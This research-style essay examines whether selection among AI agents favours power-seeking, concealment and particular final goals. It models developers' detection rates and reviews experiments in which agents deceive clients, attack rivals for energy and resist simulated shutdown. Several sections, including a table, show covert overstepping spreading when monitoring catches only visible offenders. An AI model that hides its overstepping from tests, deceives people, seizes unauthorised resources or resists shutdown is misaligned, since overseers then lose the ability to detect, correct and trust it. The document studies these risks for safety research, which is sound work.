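Most AI agents today get their compute from developers and customers. A theorem-proving agent that wants more compute has good reason to prove useful theorems and stay within its limits, and a shoe-selling agent has good reason to sell shoes honestly. Being useful and trusted helps with almost any final goal, so it is a convergent instrumental goal. More capable agents should recognise this sooner, and might therefore behave better than weaker ones.

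An agent that earns trust so that people will give it more compute is still seeking power, but by permitted means. Its good behaviour may last only as long as it needs people's approval.

Developers can select against power-seeking even if they catch only a minority of the agents that overstep their limits. Suppose an agent that stays within its limits has a fitness of 1. Taking unauthorised resources improves an agent's performance and raises its fitness to 1.2, unless the developer catches and withdraws it, in which case its fitness is 0. If the developer catches a share q of the agents that take unauthorised resources, their average fitness is 1.2 × (1 − q). This is less than 1 whenever q is more than 1/6, so catching one in five is enough to select against power-seeking.

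The threshold depends on how much an agent gains by overstepping and how much it loses if caught. If overstepping doubled an agent's fitness, the developer would have to catch more than half of the offenders. It would also have to catch more than half in the original example if it only reduced the compute of the agents it caught, so that their fitness was 0.8. More capable agents may gain more from extra resources and be harder to catch, so a test regime that selects against power-seeking among weak agents could select for it among strong ones.

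OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in tests. This was a large penalty for the model, which lost, at least for a time, the customers and compute that a release would have brought. The decision supports Boudry and Friederich's account of developers as breeders. OpenAI also gave up something valuable by imposing the penalty, since its rivals remained free to release their own models.

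Hendrycks's argument is strongest for competition between companies. If a company that tests strictly loses customers to one that doesn't, this competition can favour power-seeking models even though the stricter company selects against them. But customers could also favour the stricter company, because few businesses want an agent that might take another department's budget. Which pressure is stronger depends on whether customers can see the misbehaviour and whether it harms them. If a retailer's agent cheats suppliers, for example, the retailer may notice only the higher profits.

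### Selection for concealment

A developer can withdraw only the models it catches, so its internal tests could favour models that can get around them, even while all of its models are still under its control. Müller and colleagues make a related point about escaped AIs, comparing attempts to contain them to the use of antibiotics. Treatment that doesn't kill every bacterium favours the resistant ones, and imperfect controls would likewise favour AIs that can evade them.

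The previous example can also include agents that overstep covertly. The developer catches half of the open offenders but only a tenth of the covert ones, so their average fitness is 0.6 and 1.08 respectively. All the agents make exact copies of themselves, and the population starts with 90% that stay within their limits, 9% that overstep openly and 1% that overstep covertly.

| Rounds of selection | Stay within limits | Overstep openly | Overstep covertly | Caught in the next round |
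|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 7 | 97.9% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| 60 | 47.1% | 0.0% | 52.9% | 5.3% |

The policy works for the first seven rounds. Overstepping falls to less than a quarter of its original level, but the share of agents that the developer catches falls to about a fourteenth of its original level, so the improvement looks greater than it is. The covert agents then slowly take over. The developer could prevent this by catching 20% of them instead of 10%, which would reduce their fitness to 0.96. Deterrence therefore depends on how often the developer catches the best-hidden offenders, and the average detection rate can be misleading.

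Concealment also has to exist before selection can spread it, and successors have to inherit it. Sixty rounds would take many years if each round were the public release of a new model. They could take much less time if a developer were choosing among many candidate versions during training, or if AI systems were designing their own successors.

Boudry doubts that existing models deceive people in the relevant sense. He thinks they imitate the deceptive characters in their training text, and that a deployed model has no stake in the outcome because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. But he also says that developers respond to apparent deception by retraining models and selecting against it. If so, whether a disposition reaches the next version does depend on whether developers notice it, even if the model is only imitating a character and has no interest in spreading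 the disposition.

Boudry also says that developers have bred models to be obedient to the point of sycophancy. He treats this as a sign of domestication, but it fits Harris's model of deception equally well. A sycophantic answer wins the evaluator's approval without being more useful, so it is a mild case of gaining fitness by influencing the evaluator. Domestication by human judgement selects for whatever pleases the judges, which includes more than harmlessness.

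Boudry cites a claim by Will Rinehart that models have been scoring better on alignment tests over time. Scores would improve whether developers were removing the tendency to overstep or only its visible forms, as in the first seven rounds of the table. The same uncertainty applies to any successor of GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a model reduces its own fitness, but its lineage continues if OpenAI retrains it until it passes the tests. The lineage exponent could still be high, and what spreads would depend on whether the retraining had changed the model's willingness to exceed its scope or only its behaviour under test.

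A developer could investigate this by reserving some tests for measuring overstepping and never using them to decide which models to retrain or release. If overstepping fell on the ordinary tests but not on the reserved ones, that would suggest that the models were concealing it or had been trained narrowly to the ordinary tests. But a developer who finds a serious problem through a reserved test will want to fix it, and doing so would make the test part of the selection process.

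## What happened when populations of AI agents were put under selection?

A 2026 experiment with a simulated market showed that selection can change a trait of AI agents even when nobody rewards that trait. But neither this experiment nor the most similar ones measured whether selecting for capability makes agents more power-seeking. In the similar experiments, competition sometimes increased deception and sometimes favoured cooperation, depending on the underlying model and the simulation's rules.

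### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues ran markets of 20 agents, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. If its balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it. They then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Sonnet 4.6 write a variation of its prompt for a new agent.

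In one market, each wrong answer cost an agent 500 units, so an agent that was always wrong went bankrupt in the third round. In the other, mistakes were free, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and produce. A third, neutral condition had no payments. Each round, the researchers replaced two random agents, each with a rewritten copy of another random agent. They ran each condition ten times.

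| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market where tokens cost money, accuracy collapsed even though it had no price. Language models do better at arithmetic when they write out their working, so prompts that suppressed the working saved tokens and produced wrong answers. One late prompt from this market began "You are a silent calculator", while one from the other market included an instruction to double-check calculations. The correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and still 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection hadn't created it. The fall in accuracy was therefore a correlated response to selection on token use.

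The agents couldn't have planned these changes, because they never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The population changed because only some prompts survived. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

A buyer who checked the answers could probably have prevented the collapse. If a market imposed both charges, an agent with the final averages from the accuracy market would lose about 373 units a round, and one with the final averages from the token market would lose about 510. Both would need higher pay to stay in business, but selection would favour the accurate one. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing such a market.

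The experiment did not measure power-seeking. The agents could only solve arithmetic problems, so they had no resources to seize and no shutdown to resist. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents to the selfish ones that Hendrycks predicted, but giving customers wrong answers doesn't give an agent any influence over them. The researchers also chose two traits they already knew to be linked. Their result shows that selection can carry an unrewarded trait along with a rewarded one, but not whether power-seeking correlates with capability.

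### Why the neutral condition matters

Prompts can change in a consistent direction even if no agent is more successful than any other. In the Price equation, removing agents at random makes the selection term zero on average, so a trend that recurs across runs must come from transmission. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, perhaps because Sonnet 4.6 tended to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrote them. With only ten runs, the rise could have been chance, but Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule out a bias in the rewriting.

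The measured effect of selection depends on whether final accuracy is compared with its starting level or with the neutral condition. In the accuracy market, where mistakes cost money, final accuracy was 57 points above its starting level but only 27 points above the neutral condition. Where tokens cost money, it was 27 points below its starting level and 57 points below the neutral condition. The comparison with the neutral condition may understate the effect of selection in the accuracy market, because an average of only 0.74 agents went bankrupt there each round and their prompts were rewritten fewer times than those in the neutral condition.

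*Mutation Without Variation* (2026), which studied programs rather than prompts, provides further evidence that rewriting by language models is itself biased toward certain results. Seven models repeatedly modified programs in a small, restricted language, with 50 versions of the instructions. The programs converged on a limited range of structures even without selection.

The same could happen with power-seeking. A language model that rewrites agents' instructions might often add advice to be persistent and resourceful, whether or not agents with such advice do better. Suppose power-seeking rose from 10% to 30% under selection for capability, and from 10% to 28% in a neutral condition. Selection would explain only a small part of the rise, but a researcher without the neutral condition might attribute all of it to selection.

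An earlier experiment, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), has this problem. Populations of 12 agents played a game in which one agent could give away some of its resources and its partner received twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its resources. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. All agents in a population ran on the same model for all ten generations.

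Giving rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents and changed little overall among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. In the best run for each model, the average share that agents gave away rose by 4.35% a generation with Claude and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of five runs, those in which the first generation gave away at least half of its resources on average.

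Every model faced the same selection rule, which directly rewarded having the most resources. Under this rule, Claude agents came to give more away, so selection for accumulated resources need not favour agents that hoard them. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that such a bias could explain part of the difference between the models. The direction of change depended on the model, but their results don't show how much of the change was due to selection.

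### Does competition make agents more deceptive?

Two studies found more deception after competition, though neither put a population of agents under selection. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a "Bidding Arena" with 50 scenarios in which two agents competed for a client's contract. Each agent had a private profile of its real skills, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the agents' claims, and an auditor, who compared those claims with the profiles. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions.

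The study tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the average win rate rose from 6% before the rewrite to 37% after it. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose from 88% to 94%, and the share of turns containing deception rose from 48% to 63%. The agents became more deceptive as they adapted, but they had already deceived the client in most sessions before that.

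Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerged as an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. Their experiment can't establish this, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and no agent left more successors than another. In the Price equation, the whole change would count as transmission. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, these agents also knew they were trying to win and could work out why they had lost.

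Agents guided to be honest could also win. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract after such guidance, but about 40% of its turns still contained deception. The auditor counted more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without guidance.

The best evidence that selection would favour deception comes from a test on nine new scenarios. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won all of them with a strategy it had developed under guidance to deceive, but only 67% with one it had developed under guidance to be honest. A strategy that works in more settings should spread more widely. However, the arena did not model long-term reputations, and in a real market clients might stop hiring agents that had misled them.

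*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied competition by training two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winning version. Selection therefore acted on messages, and the model picked up the features of the winning ones.

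Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. Some relative increases were large, but the rates often remained low. For example, disinformation rose by 189% in posts by Qwen, one of the two models, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. It fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in posts by the other model, Llama.

El and Zou compared the trained models with the same models before training, so they couldn't separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of training itself. In one case, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but greater success with customers can hardly explain that increase, because the trained model's win rate against the untrained version was less than 0.1 percentage points above 50%. Training another copy of the model on randomly chosen pitches would provide a control for the effect of training alone.

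The gains in persuasion extended to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. Both studies support the premise of Harris's model that influencing evaluators can bring success. But neither measured whether agents acquired resources, resisted shutdown or tried to gain lasting influence.

### Survival and reproduction in simulated worlds

Behaviour closer to power-seeking appeared in a simulation where agents had to find energy to stay alive. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a classic model of simple agents that gather food on a grid. Their agents could move, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The researchers explained these rules in the prompt but didn't tell the agents to survive. When energy was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced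 without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps.

In a harsher test, two agents each had 20 units of energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. These figures are consistent with as few as six trials per model, in which case 83.3% would be five attacks.

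Another test asked agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of lethal poison. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it had to cross the poison. The eight models form four pairs of a larger and a smaller model from the same developer. The larger model was more willing to cross the poison in three pairs, and the two were equal in the fourth. In the test with two starving agents, the larger model attacked more often in one pair, and the other three pairs were tied. If size is a rough guide to capability, the poison results suggest that self-preservation falls as capability increases, while only one pair in the attack test suggests that it rises.

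Masumori and Ikegami think models learn survival strategies from the many examples in human writing. This fits the objection that the models were only continuing a familiar story in which starving characters fight over food. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. They take the drop as a sign that its earlier aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct, but GPT-4o may have acted out whichever scene the prompt described. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with or without the added sentence, so the explanation may differ between models. Uuk and colleagues found a similar problem with staged shutdown tests, where models sometimes appealed to the good of their organisation instead of their own survival.

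Selection could still favour an imitated behaviour, but only if agents inherited differences in it. The Sugarscape agents within a population shared one model and one system prompt, so the study is evidence about how agents behave under scarcity but doesn't show how a population changes when some agents leave more successors.

Other simulated worlds have similar limits. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents knew how much energy and lifetime they had left, and in one episode two agents repeatedly took energy from each other, one citing self-defence. *OpenLife* (2026) describes six agents that had to stay within an energy budget to keep running. Its designers organised each agent around its own persistence and assigned it no task, so the study can't show whether agents would adopt survival as a means to something else.

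### When selfish agents lost

In a simulation with inheritance and selection, selfish agents did worst. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used language models to study how human morality might have evolved among hunter-gatherers. Each run began with eight agents, two of each of four types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who shared their moral concern, kin-focused agents about relatives, and selfish agents about themselves. Prompts set the types, and offspring inherited their parents' type unchanged.

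A type survived a run if any of its members were alive at the end. Over 20 runs, universal agents survived in 12, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. Agents could hunt large animals more successfully together, so they benefited from cooperating. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked one another as rivals. In all four runs where agents couldn't see each other's types, the selfish ones soon revealed themselves through their aggression and died out.

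This result counts against the claim that selection always favours selfishness, but the rules put selfish agents at a disadvantage. Newborns had little health and usually needed food from a parent, and Zhou and colleagues defined selfish agents as giving their offspring no care. An agent that gathered resources for its descendants would count as kin-focused, the type that survived most often in the standard setting (six of eight runs). Power-seeking and selfishness are therefore different traits in this simulation. The selfish agents were also openly aggressive, so the simulation provides little evidence about agents that conceal their attempts to gain power.

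The environment can also reverse the result. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes simulated groups of agents that fish from a shared lake. Among simple rule-following agents, altruistic groups lasted longer in harsh conditions, and selfish groups did better in rich ones. Among language models, smaller ones often survived longer if they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too few fish and starved.

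### Comparing the experiments

The experiments differ in what could vary and what successors inherited, so their results are not repeated tests of one hypothesis.

| Study | What varied | What carried over | What brought success | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | A rewritten copy of a successful prompt | Accuracy or low token use | Accuracy and token use rose or fell together |
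| Ying and colleagues | An agent's instructions before and after a rewrite | The agent's own new instructions | Winning contracts | Wins rose sharply and deception rose somewhat |
| El and Zou | Messages written by one model | Training on the winning messages | Approval from a simulated audience | Harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Models, energy supply and wording | The same model and system prompt | Finding or taking energy | Behaviour differed between settings |
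| Zhou and colleagues | Moral types | An exact copy of the parent's type | Survival and reproduction | Selfish agents survived least often |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies, with a different model in each population | The survivors' advice | Having the most resources | Giving rose or fell, depending on the model |

Of these studies, only the one by Pilgrim and colleagues had a condition with inheritance but no selection. Zhou and colleagues came closest to varying final goals, but all the agents in a run used the same model, so the study can't show what happens when goals and capability both vary. Masumori and Ikegami compared models of different capability, but agents' successes and failures didn't affect which traits later generations inherited.

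### The missing experiment

Testing the argument about power-seeking would require an experiment that starts with agents that vary in capability and final goals, selects for capability alone, and measures power-seeking separately. None of these studies does this, although such an experiment may exist elsewhere in the fast-growing literature.

Researchers could begin with four models of differing capability and five final goals, such as proving theorems or selling shoes. Pairing every model with every goal would give 20 types of agent, with no correlation between capability and goals at the start. In each round, they would remove the agents that scored lowest on a set of general tasks and replace them with rewritten copies of the best. They would also give agents chances to take unauthorised resources or block a shutdown, but the results would never affect which agents survived. In a neutral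 condition, they would remove and copy agents at random.

If instrumental convergence produces the correlation, power-seeking should rise more under selection than in the neutral condition for most of the five goals. A rise among the theorem provers alone would suggest that something about their goal was responsible. An equal rise in the neutral condition would suggest that the rewriting caused it.

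Researchers would learn much less from the experiment if agents were copied exactly, because they could calculate each round's change from the agents' fitness and power-seeking. They have to run the experiment to find out whether the correlation persists as agents' instructions change, and whether it holds for agents more capable than any in the starting population.

Researchers would need more than 400 tests in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in power-seeking from 5% to 10%, even if the tests were independent. Agents with a common ancestor are not independent, which is why Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run as a single observation. An experiment with four models would also give only four observations of how power-seeking varies with capability, so researchers would have to repeat it with other models.

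A goal assigned in a prompt may not be a final goal either. An agent told to prove theorems might do so only because it follows instructions, in which case all five groups would share the same underlying goal. Training separate models to pursue different goals would be a better test but would cost much more.

A further condition could let agents keep any resources they took and use them to improve their scores, so that power-seeking would directly affect survival. Comparing this condition with selection for capability alone would show how much of any increase in power-seeking was a correlated response and how much came from the advantages of power-seeking itself.

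An easier first step would be to extend the arithmetic market, since Pilgrim and colleagues have published their code and all the evolved prompts. Researchers could replace the arithmetic with office tasks and, at the end of each run, test how willing the agents are to break rules. Prompts that reward careful work might make agents more careful to follow other people's rules, or more willing to take extra compute to check their answers.

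## Can a shared means change which final values survive?

A shared means can change which final values survive if some final goals restrain power-seeking more than others. Suppose power-seeking helps agents spread. If agents seek power equally whatever their final goals, competition makes the population more power-seeking but does not change its mix of final goals. If one goal restrains its agents, that goal becomes rarer every round, even though those agents are as capable as the rest.

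### Complete and partial convergence

Both outcomes can occur in the invented population of four types, where agents have capability (c) 1 or 2 and final goal A or B. Each agent leaves exact copies of itself. Earlier, people chose among these agents on capability alone. Here, power-seeking (s) also helps, so fitness is c + s. Agents with capability 1 have s = 0.1 whatever their goal.

In the first version, convergence is complete, and capable agents have s = 0.4 under either goal. In the second version, goal A restrains power-seeking, perhaps because it includes some concern for other people's property. Capable agents have s = 0.2 with goal A and s = 0.6 with goal B. Each version starts with 100 agents of each type.

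| Type | Complete: power-seeking | Complete: agents after one round | Partial: power-seeking | Partial: agents after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 1, goal A | 0.1 | 110 | 0.1 | 110 |
| Capability 1, goal B | 0.1 | 110 | 0.1 | 110 |
| Capability 2, goal A | 0.4 | 240 | 0.2 | 220 |
| Capability 2, goal B | 0.4 | 240 | 0.6 | 260 |

With complete convergence, agents with goal A remain exactly half of the population after any number of rounds, because each has an equally fit counterpart with goal B. With partial convergence, their share falls to 47.1% after one round and about 16% after ten.

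In the Price equation, when fitness is c + s, the selection term for goal A's share is Cov(c, g)/W + Cov(s, g)/W. The first part is zero at the start of both versions because neither goal is correlated with higher capability. The second part is zero only when convergence is complete, so it accounts for the difference between the versions. In the partial version, Cov(s, g) is −0.05, and dividing it by the average fitness, W = 1.75, gives the drop of 2.9 percentage points.

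A researcher who ignored goals could easily miss this, because both versions start with an average power-seeking of 0.25 and a covariance of 0.075 between capability and power-seeking. To tell the versions apart, the researcher would have to compare equally capable agents that have different goals.

Partial convergence also creates a correlation between capability and final goals where there was none. After one round, 46% of the capable agents have goal A, compared with 50% of the weak ones. The correlation is only about −0.04 at that point. It reaches −0.07 after three rounds, then shrinks because hardly any weak agents are left. After ten rounds it is about −0.02, even though goal A has lost two thirds of its share. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that selection has not changed how common each final goal is.

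Goal A declines faster when the gap between the two values of s is larger. With s at 0.2 and 0.6, the ratio of capable agents with goal A to capable agents with goal B halves about every four rounds. With values of 0.39 and 0.41, halving would take 83 rounds. Nearly complete convergence slows the decline but doesn't stop it, so how far goal A declines depends on how long the competition lasts.

Goals that restrain power-seeking become less common when competition rewards power-seeking and more common when competition penalises it. For example, if people penalised power-seeking and fitness were c − s, goal A would rise to 54% in the first round of the partial version.

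### Patient agents with different goals

The case for complete convergence appeared in a debate about space colonisation. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Carl Shulman (2012) imagined two civilisations that start to colonise an empty universe at around the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. The Locusts might seem likely to take nearly everything, because they devote no resources to happiness.

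Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts. They can expand at close to full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start devoting resources to happiness. Until then, they only have to send an extra instruction with their self-copying probes, which he suggested might add one part in a billion to the data the probes carry and slow them by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a far smaller difference than meteorites and uneven distances between stars would make.

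Even a trillionth would decide an endless race, since the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. But this race ends, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach. Shulman also assumed that the probes could keep their goals intact by comparing redundant copies and using error-correcting codes.

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Paul Christiano made the argument more general. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both have to survive, gather resources and defend themselves first. If people build systems that expand because expanding helps those systems achieve their goals, he wrote, natural selection should not "discriminate at all on the basis of those systems' values".

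History doesn't look like this, and Christiano gave two reasons. First, animals don't plan backwards from distant outcomes, so they evolved drives to multiply and gather resources instead. Second, parents can't choose their children's values. A charitable foundation has the same problem, because it can grow only by hiring, and new staff gradually pull its values back towards those of the people available to hire. He expected machine intelligence to remove the second obstacle by letting each generation control the values of the next.

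On his account, selection does favour patience. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and earn the same returns, but one spends less, so her fortune grows by 4% a year while the other's grows by 1%. After a century she has about 95% of their combined wealth, whatever she means to spend it on.

This makes the argument less neutral than it first appears, because how much an agent cares about the future compared with the present is part of its final goal. Christiano accepted this, and expected preferences about one's own near future to die out. He thought people's remaining long-term preferences were mostly altruistic, though he admitted he was basing this mainly on academics and intellectuals.

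A bigger limit is that agents can't postpone acting on many values. The Eudaimonians lose almost nothing by making people happy later, but an agent that objects to taking servers without permission violates that value as soon as it takes them. An agent that cares about people alive today can't leave them without food until the race is over. Agents with values like these are in the partial version of the example, however patient and capable they are. Much of ordinary morality, including promises, property and consent, restricts what people may do in pursuing their goals, and Shulman's argument gives no reason to expect these restrictions to survive.

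One commenter, apparently the economist Robin Hanson, agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. Another commenter worried about mutants at the frontier, and about colonists having to use all their resources to defend what they had captured.

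A commenter on Christiano's post asked why agents that plan far ahead and keep their values should be able to compete with agents that do neither. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it wins some irreversible victory first. The commenter then clarified that the value-stable agents people could build in time might be too inefficient to survive against other designs, even if one of them could last without rivals. The exchange does not settle how much keeping a goal fixed disadvantages an agent.

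### When means become ends

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that selection eventually removes the separation between means and ends. In his view, the drives that Omohundro described are the only real purposes. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's central claim: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." (A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth.) For example, animals need food to survive and reproduce, but people enjoy dinner for its own sake, including people who never intend to have children.

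Anthony Berglas's *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* describes how survival, at first only a means, might replace the final goals of AI systems. In his example, several superintelligent machines make paperclips until a random error leaves one of them with no goal except to survive. It no longer wastes resources on paperclips, so it becomes better at surviving than the others and displaces them. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because the pencil may stand for a long time but never rights itself once it has fallen.

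The story contains two mechanisms that are easier to judge separately. The overhead of making paperclips belongs in the selection term of the Price equation. One-way drift belongs in the transmission term and can occur without any difference in fitness. If one successor in a thousand lost its final goal each round and none regained one, about 37% of the population would still have a final goal after 1,000 rounds.

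Error-correcting codes would prevent almost all of this drift in a program that copies itself exactly. They would do much less for a line of models that developers retrain for every release, because retraining causes drift even if the copying is perfect.

The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* develops Land's position in more detail. It argues that when agents compete and improve themselves in rich environments, goals that involve gaining intelligence and keeping options open have a systematic advantage over goals that don't, though it doesn't claim that intelligent machines will be kind. The essay expects intelligence to be the means that eventually becomes an end in itself, because it is useful in every niche, while a trait such as a claw is useful in only one.

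A fixed, narrow goal is supposed to put an agent at a disadvantage because keeping the goal takes work that its competitors don't do. A paperclip maximiser has to learn enough physics, economics and strategy to beat all its rivals, while keeping its idea of a paperclip coherent as its picture of the world changes. A person can recognise a paperclip as a piece of bent wire, but a mind that plans in terms of some future physics would have to keep translating between that physics and a human-sized object. The agent also has to keep paperclips as its ultimate purpose after it works out that this purpose came from an accident of training, and it must reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable.

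The essay doesn't estimate how much an agent loses by keeping a fixed goal, and the argument depends heavily on the size of that loss. Suppose a fixed-goal agent and a rival start with equal shares, and keeping the goal reduces the first agent's growth by a constant proportion each round.

| Cost of keeping the goal, per round | Rounds until its share falls from 50% to 10% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21 |
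| 1% | 219 |
| 0.1% | About 2,200 |
| One part in a trillion | About 2.2 trillion |

Shulman's figure of a trillionth belongs in the last row, while the essay's argument needs a figure much nearer the top. His figure is for carrying a goal, and the essay is about understanding one. But his probes could also avoid most of the translation. He suggested that they might carry only an instruction to obey later orders that follow behind the frontier. Someone else could then work out what a paperclip is, and this would have to be done only once.

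The human evidence is mixed. According to the essay, an old urge to explore the next valley has grown into rockets and maps of the early universe, which suggests that simple drives change a lot when attached to a powerful mind. This supports the idea that means can become ends. But the essay also points out that people use birth control and ruin their lives over chess. People have acquired many ends that do nothing for survival or reproduction, and selection has not yet narrowed their ends to anything like the pursuit of intelligence.

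Christiano's explanation of animal drives also suggests that means harden into ends most readily in weak agents, which is the opposite of Land's trend. If evolution gave animals a direct appetite for food and territory because they were poor planners, the appetite is a substitute for planning. A fox that simply wants rabbits doesn't have to work out that it needs calories, and an agent that can work this out has less need of the appetite. The best AI example so far fits this trend, since the agent that came to value keys instead of the chests they opened was a very simple system.

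### Values that shift without converging

*The Obliqueness Thesis*, by Jessica Taylor, rejects both Land's view and the strong form of orthogonality in favor of a position between them. Taylor formulates Land's view as the Diagonality Thesis, which holds that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. In her view, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. She thinks much of a mind is oblique, meaning that it changes as the agent gets smarter but not towards one fixed destination.

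Some of her reasons concern agents of modest intelligence. An animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have the values of social animals, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty. Agents with little intelligence also tend to have inconsistent preferences, which others can exploit by offering them a series of trades that each look good but together leave them poorer. More intelligent agents should have fewer such preferences. Some goals therefore fit some levels of intelligence better than others, though no single goal is favored overall.

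Another argument is that an observer can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by its behaviour alone. Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain is 50%, and carrying an umbrella is worth 4 to her if it rains and −1 if it doesn't. The expected value is 1.5. A second person thinks the chance of rain is two thirds but cares half as much about getting wet, so the umbrella is worth 2 to him if it rains and −1 if it doesn't. His expected value is 1. If all the stakes in rainy weather are half as large for him, his expected values are always two thirds of hers, and the two will always make the same choice. Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it would be odd if it had no effect on values. She treats this as one of her weaker arguments, since intelligence might also leave some part of an agent's beliefs unchanged.

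Her clearest analogy for an oblique change is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it runs. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. The algorithm still revises their probabilities to make them more consistent with its other results, but they don't have to end at any particular value. Reflection might change an agent's values in the same way.

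One commenter disagreed, maintaining that an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still reach any coherent set of goals if its picture of the world was close to reality. Taylor herself offered only a rough objection to diagonality, that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible and coherent. In the discussion she added that values were "probably nearly Diagonal", which is closer to Land's view than her thesis requires, though she wasn't sure what she meant by "nearly".

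The selection argument in the 2026 essay requires some agents to outgrow others, whereas under Taylor's thesis a population's final goals can change just because an agent or its successors become smarter. In the version of the example with complete convergence, neither goal has a fitness advantage. But if one in ten of the new capable agents with goal A reinterprets it so thoroughly that it now has goal B, goal A still falls to 46.6% in one round, slightly further than it fell under partial convergence. If one in ten of the capable agents with goal B also moved to goal A, the shares would not change. Obliqueness gives a reason to expect final goals to move as capability rises, but it doesn't predict which ones will gain.

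### Which replies answer the selection argument?

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often reply that it concerns which minds are possible, not which are likely. This is a good answer to the claim in Berglas's title that natural selection defeats the thesis, because selection could eliminate every existing paperclip maximiser without making one impossible to design. But *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants this at the outset, and the reply leaves open which final goals would survive competition.

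The "for now" reply does address selection. A paperclip maximiser can do science and hoard compute for now, with almost no added disadvantage, and switch to making paperclips later. If so, it has the same fitness as an agent that values power for its own sake, and convergence is complete.

The 2026 essay answers that this only explains why agents would seek power at a given moment, while selection tests whether their motives hold up over a long time, through reflection and changes in how they see the world. That test is fair, but it applies to both agents. An agent that values intelligence as an end can also discover that an accident of training gave it that value, and the essay doesn't explain why that agent's motives should survive the discovery any better.

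Agents that seek power as a means may even be fitter than agents that seek it for its own sake. In an earlier example, overstepping limits was an advantage only if the developer caught fewer than one in six offenders. An agent that wants power as a means can overstep under a lax developer and behave under a strict one, while an agent that wants power for its own sake may overstep under both, and the strict developer then withdraws it. This flexibility helps more when conditions vary more.

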